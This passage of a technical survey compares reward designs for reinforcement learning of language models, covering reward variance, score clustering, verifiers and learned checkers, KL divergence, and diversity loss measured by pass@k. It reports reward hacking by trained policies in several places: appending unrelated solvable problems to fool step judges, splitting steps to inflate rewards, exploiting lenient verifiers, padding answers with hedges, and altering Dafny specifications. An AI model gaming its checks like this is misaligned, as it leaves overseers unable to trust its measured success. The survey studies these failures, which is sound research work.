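A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The proof rules out a slow start followed by rapid acceleration by showing that low variance also limits how quickly the gradient can grow. The limit applies to both the proxy reward and the gold reward. As a result, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, and the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another, because the two policies give different answers.

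Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, using ArmoRM, an open reward model, as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models, all labelled according to ArmoRM. For a sixth, they divided ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept every ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. They put all the reward models on the same overall scale before training the policy. The table leaves out two of the intermediate mixtures.

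| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy, half of prompts with the policy's own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Proxy, only other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% |
| ArmoRM (gold reward) | 0.256 | 100% |

The model with shrunken gaps raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. During roughly the first pass through the data, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward did. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell, which is the over-optimisation described earlier.

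After half a pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in gold reward, while accuracy on the policy's answers correlated at −0.28. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. In similar experiments on Pythia-1B, variance correlated with the gain at only 0.26 to 0.41.

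High variance made training faster, but the accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the reference model.

The main experiments used RLOO, which compares each answer with the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In GRPO, that division would cancel the shrinking almost completely, so training with the sixth reward model would have nearly the same effect as training with ArmoRM. Razin and colleagues also ran GRPO with four public reward models. On Pythia-1B, the one with the lowest variance (0.405) produced the largest gold gain, 0.131. The one with the highest variance (0.549) was also the least accurate, and produced a gain of 0.080. On two Llama policies, the four gains were close together. High variance therefore didn't guarantee a large gain. RLOO gave similar results with the same reward models.

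The theory also covers right-or-wrong rewards, whose variance is p(1−p), where p is the success rate. On a prompt with a 1% success rate, the variance is 0.0099, and 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. A graded score would still produce an update for those groups, and would help most there if it gives nearly correct attempts higher scores.

### Differences between equally good answers

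Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that the source of the variance matters more than its size. Differences between good and bad answers help the policy learn, while differences between equally good answers give it something irrelevant to pursue. They measure the two separately, treating any score gap up to a tolerance ε as a tie:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two answers scores higher by more than ε.
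- Specificity is the probability that two equally good answers score within ε of each other.

Most benchmarks treat one answer in each pair as better, so they test only whether a reward model can pick it out. Viswanathan and colleagues show what this misses with the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. They scored answers with Skywork V1, a widely used reward model. The table treats seven of those answers as a GRPO group and shows the advantages that the scores and a verifier would each produce.

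| Answer | Correct? | Skywork V1 score | Advantage from the score | Advantage from a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Yes | −1.3 | 1.39 | 0.63 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 | 1.34 | 0.63 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Yes | −15.4 | −0.38 | 0.63 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 | −0.87 | 0.63 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 | −0.81 | −1.58 |
| Martina Hingis | No | −21.9 | −1.20 | −1.58 |

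The scores would train the policy away from two correct answers, and they would discourage one of these, Farah, more strongly than Sock, which is incorrect. Even so, with a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83% on the full list of answers, though its specificity is only 25%.

Irrelevant score differences also matter more as the policy improves. Suppose a reward model adds 1 for a correct answer, plus a style bonus that is unrelated to correctness and has a variance of 0.05.

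| Success rate | Variance from correctness | Share of total variance from correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 83% |
| 90% | 0.09 | 64% |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 49% |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 17% |

The updates mostly teach correctness when the success rate is 50%, but mostly style when it reaches 99%. Skipping the division by the standard deviation would make the later updates smaller without changing the shares that go to correctness and style. With a verifier that makes no errors, correctness's share is always 100%.

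### Grouping the scores

Viswanathan and colleagues propose merging similar scores as a remedy. In their simplest model, answers are either good or bad, and the reward model adds an error of up to half the gap between the two groups. The raw scores rank every good answer above every bad one, but equally good answers rarely tie. Merging scores within a larger tolerance creates more ties but also hides some real differences, so the average of discriminative ability and specificity never exceeds 5/6. A cut-off halfway between the groups, which in effect turns the score back into a right-or-wrong label, gives a perfect 1 on both measures.

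In practice nobody knows where the cut-off should be, so the method estimates which scores are too close to distinguish. It runs the reward model four times on each answer, randomly switching off 2% of the model's units each time, and measures how much the score varies. From this it calculates the probability that two answers' true scores differ by less than a chosen amount. It puts answers in the same cluster only if that probability is high for every pair in the cluster, and then gives each answer its cluster's rank as the new reward. If all eight answers fall into one cluster, GRPO makes no update, just as when a verifier gives all eight the same label.

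Clustering scores can't correct a wrong ranking. For Skywork V1, Viswanathan and colleagues merged scores that were probably within 10 points of each other. If the uncertainty in each score is small, the seven Wimbledon answers form two clusters. The higher one contains Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh, and the lower one groups two correct answers, Cabal and Farah, with the two wrong ones.

On a benchmark of prompts with several correct answers, clustering raised the specificity of all four reward models tested but lowered their discriminative ability. For Skywork V1, specificity rose from 42% to 53%, while discriminative ability fell from 99% to 97%. A stricter measure, the share of prompts on which every correct answer scored above every wrong one, fell further, from 99% to 75%.

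A controlled experiment shows the harm that clustering is supposed to prevent. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of answers to prompts with checkable instructions. In 80% of the pairs, the preferred answer was the correct one. In the other 20%, the answers were equally correct or equally wrong, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores improved at the task at first, then got worse as it filled its answers with hedges. A policy trained on clustered scores hedged less and kept its accuracy. We would expect the later decline under raw scores from the variance table, since the hedging bonus matters more once most answers are correct.

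In the most realistic test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four public reward models and no verifier. Half of the 60,000 prompts came from mathematics and instruction-following datasets, and half from real conversations with chatbots. They used GRPO with groups of eight and ran each setting three times. The table shows accuracy on MATH in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs. The model scored 47.2% before this training.

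| Reward model | Raw, β = 0.01 | Clustered, β = 0.01 | Raw, β = 0.05 | Clustered, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 ± 1.3 | 49.6 ± 0.5 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 ± 1.6 | 47.8 ± 1.5 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 39.5 ± 0.9 | 45.9 ± 1.4 | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 ± 27.0 | 38.0 ± 2.3 | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

With raw scores, the stronger KL penalty gave higher average accuracy for all four reward models. The improvement is clear for Skywork V1 (3.9 points) and GRM (9.0 points). For Skywork V2 it is about as large as the variation between runs, and ArmoRM's results vary too much to support any conclusion. Under the weaker penalty, training with GRM made the model 7.7 points worse at mathematics than before training.

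Clustering raised average accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, and helped most where raw scores had done worst. Both exceptions involved Skywork V2. The drop to 33.4% came from one failed run, in which the model answered the worked examples in the test prompt instead of the question. Viswanathan and colleagues saw the same failure with raw scores and concluded that clustering never does significantly worse. But three runs per setting are too few to rule out that clustering sometimes makes such failures more likely.

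ArmoRM, which gave the lowest accuracy here, was also the gold reward in Razin and colleagues' main experiments. Their finding that a proxy can beat the gold reward is therefore about ArmoRM's scores for general chat answers, which may not reflect correctness. But graded scores can also teach correctness, since the policy gained 4.7 points on MATH without an answer key when trained with Skywork V1's raw scores and the stronger penalty.

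## On the same tasks, which reward gives higher accuracy for the same KL divergence?

A fair comparison needs training runs that differ only in the reward, with the same starting model, prompts, algorithm and amount of computation. The results should show accuracy against KL rather than training steps, because one reward may move the policy faster than the other. Suppose that after 500 steps run A has reached a KL of 20 nats and run B has reached 5. Run A could then be more accurate even if run B was more accurate at every KL up to 5 nats.

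Researchers more often fix β and compare the final accuracy. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, tries several rewards on the same verifiable tasks, all with β = 0.001. But the same β can lead to very different KLs. A pass-or-fail reward that the reference model earns half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5. With β = 0.1, its optimal policy is almost always correct and has a KL of 0.69 nats. With the same β, the optimal policy for a Gaussian score with the same standard deviation has a KL of 12.5 nats.

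*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used verifiable rewards for mathematics and learned reward models for safety, so its results don't show how the two kinds of reward would compare on either task.

Accuracy also has to be measured by a grader that is independent of the reward, because a model can earn more reward while becoming less accurate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO runs with a verifier that accepted some wrong answers. Over 20 rounds, the share of test answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both changes occurred with all five random seeds. In theory, the optimal policy for a pass-or-fail reward is never less accurate than the reference model, so these runs ended far from that optimum.

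### Why KL figures from different papers rarely compare

Papers define KL divergence differently. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) uses the KL of whole answers, while *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (2026) averages over tokens. There are also two ways to compute the average per token. Suppose a policy writes one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, and the log-ratio of each whole answer is 10 nats. The estimated KL per answer is 10 nats. Pooling all 1,100 tokens gives 0.018 nats per token, but averaging within each answer first gives 0.055.

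KL per answer can also rise while KL per token stays constant. At 0.02 nats per token, for example, lengthening answers from 500 to 2,000 tokens raises the KL per answer from 10 to 40 nats.

The choice of estimator matters most when the policy rarely picks a token that the reference model often picks. Suppose the reference model chooses between two tokens equally often, and the policy now picks one of them 99.99% of the time. The true KL is 0.69 nats. Each sample of the common token gives 0.69 with K1 (the plain log-ratio) but only 0.19 with K3. The rare token has a K3 value of nearly 5,000, which raises K3's expected value to 0.69, but a batch of 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of not including that token. Two teams could therefore log 0.69 and 0.19 nats for the same policy, although both estimators are correct on average.

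KL divergence also depends on the prompts and the reference model. In the Tülu 3 experiments, Lambert and colleagues logged KL on the training prompts and accuracy on test questions. They reached the same training reward from two starting points, a supervised fine-tuned model and a DPO-trained version of it. With the same β, the run that started from the supervised model had a larger KL, because that model was initially worse at the task.

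Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, show that KL values are of little use for comparing models, even with the same data and training code. They trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the smallest reached the highest accuracy with relatively low KL. Its developers had already trained it for reasoning, and it wrote 450 to 500 tokens per answer, compared with 150 to 180 for the others. On ARC, a set of science questions, its KL again stayed near zero, but it had the lowest accuracy, while the most accurate model had moved far from its starting point. A low KL can mean either that the model hardly needed to change or that it hardly learned.

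### Adding a reward model's score to a verifier

Tülu 3 (2024) is the oldest of the head-to-head comparisons and the only one that plots accuracy against KL. Lambert and colleagues trained an intermediate DPO checkpoint with PPO for about 100,000 episodes, or 13 passes through GSM8K's training problems. They trained separately on GSM8K, MATH and prompts with checkable constraints, with β between 0.01 and 0.1. Each of the three prompt sets produced models that beat the starting checkpoint on the corresponding test. On GSM8K and MATH, though, a larger KL didn't necessarily bring a higher training reward.

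They then extended the GSM8K sweep down to β = 0.001. Runs with a larger KL typically had lower average scores across the full set of evaluations, which covers much more than arithmetic. The training reward did not reflect this decline. With the constraint prompts, a low β also led to reward hacking, as Mroueh points out in arguing for a KL penalty.

The comparison of rewards used the same six values of β on GSM8K. One set of runs used only the verifier's reward, and the other added a reward model's score to it. The verifier's reward alone did better on the GSM8K test. Adding the score made the results noisier, especially the averages across all evaluations. Contrary to the pattern above, the run with the largest KL divergence in this comparison had the highest average.

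This fits the earlier point that choosing among equally correct answers increases KL divergence without improving accuracy. If the scores of correct answers are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, this choice adds about 200 nats to the optimal policy's KL divergence at β = 0.05. Real runs stop long before that, but some of the change in their policies is still toward higher-scoring correct answers.

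The experiment doesn't include a run that uses only a reward model. Lambert and colleagues did run PPO with only a reward model, but as an alternative to DPO in the preference-tuning stage, with three times as many episodes and different settings. Its average scores were slightly lower than DPO's. In the verifier runs, initializing PPO's value model from the reward model gave higher GSM8K scores than initializing it from the DPO checkpoint.

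For the final 8-billion-parameter model, training on verifiable rewards raised GSM8K accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6% and MATH accuracy from 42.0% to 43.7%. Some runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other tests, so the team didn't choose them. The 70-billion-parameter model's KL stayed well below 1, probably because of a lower learning rate. Its MATH score rose by only 0.7 points, and its GSM8K score stayed at 93.5%. In an earlier attempt with a higher learning rate, the KL had sometimes exploded and average scores had dropped.

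### A learned checker against a matching rule

Many exam questions have answers that a simple rule can't check. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their exam data had a single numerical answer suitable for rule-based checking. For questions across many subjects, the figure was 45.4%.

Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics and on university exam questions from dozens of subjects, with 30,000 training questions from each set. One reward was a rule that gave 1 if the reference answer appeared in the model's answer. The other came from RM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter network that compares the end of the model's answer with the reference answer and returns 1 or 0. RM-7B is better described as a learned verifier than as a reward model, the term Su and colleagues use, because it was trained on 160,000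 correctness labels from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and not on preferences. All runs used β = 0.01.

With RLOO, accuracy in mathematics rose from 43.4% to 58.5% with the rule-based reward and to 63.0% with RM-7B. In the other subjects, it rose from 15.0% to 26.3% with the rule-based reward and to 28.1% with RM-7B.

Instead of 1 or 0, RM-7B can also return its probability that the answer is correct. Across three algorithms, this changed accuracy in mathematics by less than one point. In the other subjects, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 3.9. Su and colleagues suggest that the probability helps in ambiguous cases, where a binary reward doesn't show how uncertain the checker is. A graded version of the rule, which measured the overlap in words between the two answers, reached only 44.6% in mathematics and 16.6% in the other subjects with RLOO, barely better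 than no training. This rule gives correct answers less reward if they contain extra words.

The difference between the rule and RM-7B grew with more training data. The table shows accuracy in per cent with RLOO and pass-or-fail rewards.

| Training questions | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, RM-7B | Other subjects, rule | Other subjects, RM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
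| 40,000 | 62.1 | 64.1 | 24.0 | 32.4 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 80,000 | 61.4 | 64.8 | 18.0 | 34.6 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

The rule's results look like over-optimisation, even though its reward involves no learned score. This may be because such a rule accepts any answer containing the right text, including one that lists several candidates. KL measurements would show whether the policy had drifted unusually far when its accuracy fell.

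The grading somewhat favours RM-7B, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both graded the test answers and supplied the verdicts used to train RM-7B. A policy trained with RM-7B could therefore benefit from the grader's mistakes. The grader agreed closely with GPT-4o, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 in the other subjects. Ordinary grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain the largest gaps, but training can steer a policy towards answers that the grader misjudges.

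*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also compares rule-based and model-based checkers as training rewards, and finds that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) recommends rule-based checkers wherever they accept nearly all correct answers and few wrong ones, because policies can learn to exploit model-based ones.

### A learned judge of each step against the answer key

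A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a solution, while an answer key covers only the final result. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained such models without an answer key. They used Qwen3-32B to check each solution 16 times, labeled each step correct or incorrect by majority vote, and trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the labels.

These judges provided the rewards for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after supervised fine-tuning on 113,000 problems. The runs used GRPO on 17,000 further problems, with 16 answers per problem and β = 0.001. One judge explained every step before giving a final yes or no, and another gave its verdicts without explanations. In the main runs, the policy received only the final verdict, as a 1 or 0, provided its answer was in the right format. These runs therefore compare two sources of a binary label and don't test a binary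 reward against a continuous one.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks. For the middle column, the model always chose its most probable next token. The last column averages 16 sampled answers per problem, and its mean across benchmarks was calculated for this report from the individual scores.

| Reward | One answer per problem | Average of 16 answers |
|---|---|---|
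| None (fine-tuned model) | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| Answer key | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Judge without explanations | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| Judge with explanations | 47.4 | 45.2 |

The 16-answer figures are more reliable, since two of the benchmarks have just 30 problems each and, with one answer per problem, one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. In the 16-answer figures, the judge with explanations still leads, but the judge without explanations falls behind the answer key. The answer key's lead over that judge is larger in the training curves on three of the benchmarks, at 38% against 34.0%. Yet the judge without explanations was slightly better than the one with them at finding the first wrong step in a standard test (an F1 score of 67.5 against 65.7), so a reward's quality on fixed answers didn't predict how well a policy would learn from it.

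On the training prompts, a learned reward model cannot beat the true label, at least for an optimal policy, because tilting by the true label gives the highest accuracy available at each KL divergence. A learned reward model may still do better on the benchmarks, because they contain new problems, where the reasoning behind an answer matters.

Lower KL on the training prompts doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on other problems. Suppose the reference model solves a problem soundly 30% of the time, reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and reaches a wrong answer by flawed reasoning the other 60%. Filtering its answers with the answer key gives a policy with a KL of 0.92 nats, but a quarter of that policy's answers still rely on flawed reasoning. Filtering with a perfect judge of steps leaves only the sound solutions, at a KL of 1.20 nats. Both policies score 100% on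 this problem. But if they reason soundly just as often on new problems, and flawed reasoning still succeeds one time in seven, the policy trained on the answer key will score 79% and the other 100%.

The judge also had advantages unrelated to the form of the reward. It had learned from a model much larger than the policy, and it wrote an analysis of every sampled answer, which takes far more computation than comparing two numbers. Training with the judge therefore used more compute for the same number of steps.

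The judge was also unsafe to optimise without restrictions. When Rahman and colleagues removed the format rules, the policy learned to attach an unrelated problem that it could already solve, and both judges marked the solution correct. Within 50 to 100 steps, the reward reached its maximum and test accuracy fell almost to zero.

The policy also exploited a more detailed reward. In one version, 40% of the reward came from the share of steps that the judge marked correct, and the policy learned to split simple operations into many steps. One solution grew from 19 steps to 39 during training. This version of the reward performed worst of the four tested.

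### Partial credit from a program verifier

A reward can give partial credit without being learned. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The verifier breaks this task into smaller claims called proof obligations, such as the claim that a loop never reads past the end of an array. When an attempt fails, the verifier lists the obligations it couldn't prove.

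Their reward gives up to 1 point for the weighted share of obligations proved, plus 2 points for a complete proof. It subtracts 1 point if the program changes the specification, and 3 if it tells the verifier to assume something it should prove. They fix the list of obligations in advance, so the policy can't raise its score by adding trivial ones. For comparison, they trained the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model with a reward of 1 for a sound, complete proof and 0 for anything else. The table shows the percentage of unseen programs each model verified.

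| Training | Writing the code and its proof | Repairing a proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.4 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Partial credit | 93.5 | 76.7 |

The code-writing test had 124 programs, so the gap there is 28. On the 129 repair problems, the gap is only two, which could easily be chance.

Ma and colleagues attribute the large gap to groups in which every attempt fails, because GRPO can learn from these groups only if the reward gives partial credit. This is surely part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why repair benefited so little, since the untrained model succeeded about two-thirds of the time on both tasks. Failures may have been more concentrated on particular programs when the model was writing code than when it was repairing it, with some programs failing on every attempt and others nearly always passing.

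The pass-or-fail reward gave 0 both to cheating by altering the specification and to an honest failure, while the graded reward ranked the cheating lower. This difference could matter early in training, when the models that Ma and colleagues tested failed the integrity check on 10% to 45% of their submissions. The code-writing runs also used a helper model to complete unfinished proofs, and each helper was trained with the same kind of reward as its main model. The helper added 4.8 points in the partial-credit run. The 22.5-point gap therefore reflects the whole reward design, not just partial credit.

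### The results side by side

Each row of the table compares two rewards on the same model and task. Su and colleagues' figures are for RLOO with 30,000 training questions.

| Study | Reward A | Reward B | Task | Accuracy, A and B (%) | KL given with the results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues | Verifier | Verifier plus reward-model score | GSM8K | A higher (shown as curves) | Yes |
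| Su and colleagues | Matching rule | Learned checker | School mathematics | 58.5 and 63.0 | No (β = 0.01) |
| Su and colleagues | Matching rule | Learned checker | Other subjects | 26.3 and 28.1 | No (β = 0.01) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Answer key | Step judge with explanations | Six mathematics benchmarks | 43.9 and 47.4 | No (β = 0.001) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Answer key | Step judge without explanations | Six mathematics benchmarks | 43.9 and 44.1 | No (β = 0.001) |
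| Ma and colleagues | Pass or fail | Partial credit | Writing verified code | 71.0 and 93.5 | No (β = 0.02) |
| Ma and colleagues | Pass or fail | Partial credit | Repairing proofs | 75.2 and 76.7 | No (β = 0.02) |

Without KL figures, a result can show which reward produced the more accurate model after a given amount of training, but not which gave higher accuracy for the same KL divergence, because the more accurate model may also have moved further from the reference model.

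Some conclusions hold regardless of KL because they concern the best accuracy each reward reached. In Su and colleagues' larger experiment, the matching rule peaked at 63.1% in mathematics and 26.2% in the other subjects, below the learned checker's lowest results of 63.4% and 30.8%. Knowing each run's KL couldn't reverse that order, although the margin in mathematics is small and the shared grader remains a concern. Ma and colleagues also reported each run's best checkpoint, so their 22.5-point gap is a difference between peaks. But the partial-credit run was still improving when training stopped, and a longer pass-or-fail run might have improved too.

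None of these studies compares a verifier with a preference-trained reward model used alone, on the same task and at the same KL. Tülu 3 comes closest, and its result favours the verifier for arithmetic. The learned rewards that did better in other studies were trained to judge correctness, and were compared with either a rule that missed many correct answers or an answer key that ignored the reasoning. Their success is evidence that better checking helps, but it provides little evidence about whether a preference score could match an accurate check at the same KL.

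## How much variety do the model's answers lose?

Most of the accuracies in the previous section measure one attempt per question. With hundreds of attempts per question, a model trained on verifiable rewards often solves fewer problems than the reference model it started from. A common explanation is that training makes its answers too alike, so when its usual approach fails, further attempts fail too. Training on preference scores also reduces variety, and in theory it should do so even with perfect optimisation.

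### Entropy, distinct answers and pass@k

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are. It is the average of −ln π(y) over the policy's own answers. In the prime-number example from the first section, entropy is 1.05 nats for the reference model, 0.80 for the policy that kept both correct methods, and 0.33 for the one that dropped the round-sums method. The filtered model's entropy is also lower than the reference model's, at 0.64 nats, because it no longer gives the wrong answer, so lower entropy isn't always a loss.

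Another approach is to sample many answers and count the distinct ones. The result depends on what counts as distinct, since two proofs can use different variable names and still be the same proof.

The most common measure in work on verifiable rewards is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, this chance is 1 − (1−p)ᵏ. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling n answers and calculating the share of all possible sets of k of those answers that contain at least one correct answer. They then average over problems.

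Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2%. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

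Pass@k depends only on each problem's success rate, so it doesn't change if the model swaps one correct method for another. A loss of variety lowers pass@k only if it makes the model less successful on some problems. For example, suppose a model uses method A 70% of the time and method B 30% of the time, and only B works on a certain problem. If training on other problems teaches the model to always use A, its success rate on this problem falls from 30% to zero.

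### The reference model overtakes the trained one

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their reference models in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the reference models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter reference model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts per problem. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily.

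Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the reference model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result on easier problems. When giving its most probable answer, a small Qwen model got 29 GSM8K problems wrong before training and right afterwards. With 64 random samples per problem, the untrained model solved all 29.

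Yue and colleagues also measured how predictable the trained model's answers were under the reference model, and found them typical of the reference model's own answers. This evidence is weaker because it covers only two problems and because the measure, perplexity, averages over tokens. A difference of 0.01 nats per token is hard to see in perplexity, but over 2,000 tokens it makes an answer about 500 million times less likely.

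Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, until its entropy matched the reference model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the reference model's, so low entropy explains only part of the gap. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.001) during training left pass@1 about the same but gave a much lower pass@128 than training with no penalty.

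### How much of the lead is guessing?

With enough attempts, a model can get a numerical answer right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have a 64% chance of including the correct answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the model's answers are correct. Random guessing scores almost nothing on this measure unless τ is tiny.

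Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, compared the 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO's recipe to its reference model, Qwen2.5-32B. They counted a correct answer only if a judge model also rated the reasoning as sound. With ordinary pass@k, the reference model caught up as usual, but with this stricter measure the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the reference model's training data cut-off. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was none on Minerva.

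Lucky guesses can't explain the whole pattern, though. Passing a full set of unit tests by luck is almost impossible, yet Yue and colleagues saw the reference model overtake the trained one in code as well. They also read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it could solve, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the reference model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Lucky guesses probably exaggerate the reference model's lead on competition mathematics, but the loss of coverage in code looks real.

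### New solutions hidden by losses

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its average pass@k falls, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked both gains and losses. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 passes through the data, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. Some problems that the reference model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable.

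Some of these gains may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and could then succeed within the next 256 attempts without having learned anything. Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence in a second experiment, where they updated the model only on problems for which all eight answers were wrong. Pass@256 rose above the reference model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO normally produces no update from such groups, so they used a version that gives wrong answers a reward of −1 and lowers their probability even when every answer is wrong. Updating only on problems that the model already solved more often tended to lower pass@256.

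They call updates on already solvable problems overtraining. If one answer in eight is correct, and the true success rate is also one in eight, pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further updates can then only make the model more reliable on that problem, at the risk of narrowing its answers elsewhere. This argument is slightly overstated, because one success in eight attempts doesn't show that the true rate is one in eight. A problem with a 1% success rate produces at least one success in eight attempts about 8% of the time, and its pass@256 is 92%.

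The harm from training too long is clearer. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping early would have avoided most of that loss with almost no reduction in accuracy.

Chen and colleagues also tested a method that weights each problem by how much an update could still raise pass@k, and skips problems the model already solves often. On OlympiadBench, pass@1 rose from 28.5% for the reference model to 37.1%, while pass@256 stayed at 78.5%. GRPO reached a higher pass@1 of 39.6%. On AIME 2025, the method raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, but that is only three more problems out of 30.

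### Can training combine old skills into new ones?

A model may also learn to solve a new problem by combining skills it already has. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a model first learned functions such as f and g, without examples that combined them. Reinforcement learning then taught it to compute f(g(x)). *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that a trained model kept its lead over the untrained model up to k = 512 if it had first learned the separate skills through supervised fine-tuning. Without enough of those skills, it lost that lead by k = 32.

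*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter limit. Its models learned to solve chains of three to five algebra problems only if their fine-tuning data had included chains of two. Models that could solve each part but hadn't been trained on chains didn't improve at all. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, possibly because the experiments used different tasks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the wider dispute unresolved and suggests that training adds most near the limit of what the starting model can do. Together, these results count against the claim that training on verifiable rewards never adds a new ability, but the new abilities depended heavily on what the model had already learned.

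### Why a pass-or-fail reward can collapse the answers

In theory, a verifiable reward needn't reduce the variety of correct answers, since the optimal policy raises all their probabilities by the same factor. Dymetman explains why real training can produce a very different policy.

Every policy that is always correct earns the same average reward, so only the KL penalty favours the more varied ones, and its influence shrinks with β. For any two policies A and B, the difference in the training objective is

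J(A) − J(B) = (success rate of A − success rate of B) − β × (KL of A − KL of B)

In one of Dymetman's examples, a prompt has three correct answers and two wrong ones, and the reference model is right half the time. Policy A is right 98% of the time but gives the same correct answer in 88% of cases. Policy B is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. The KL divergence from the reference model is 1.22 nats for A and 0.44 nats for B. Policy A therefore scores higher on the objective whenever β is below 0.05/0.78, or about 0.064. Many of the training runs described so far used a smaller β.

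The filtered model would beat both policies at a small β, since it is always correct and has a KL of only 0.69 nats. But a real network may be unable to represent it. A network can easily learn to repeat one answer by giving each of its tokens a probability close to 1. Keeping thousands of correct answers in proportion requires the right probabilities at every point where the answers diverge. For some checks, no model that generates one token at a time can do this exactly. If the network can't represent the filtered model, a small β pushes training towards the policy with the highest success rate among those it can represent, which may be very repetitive.

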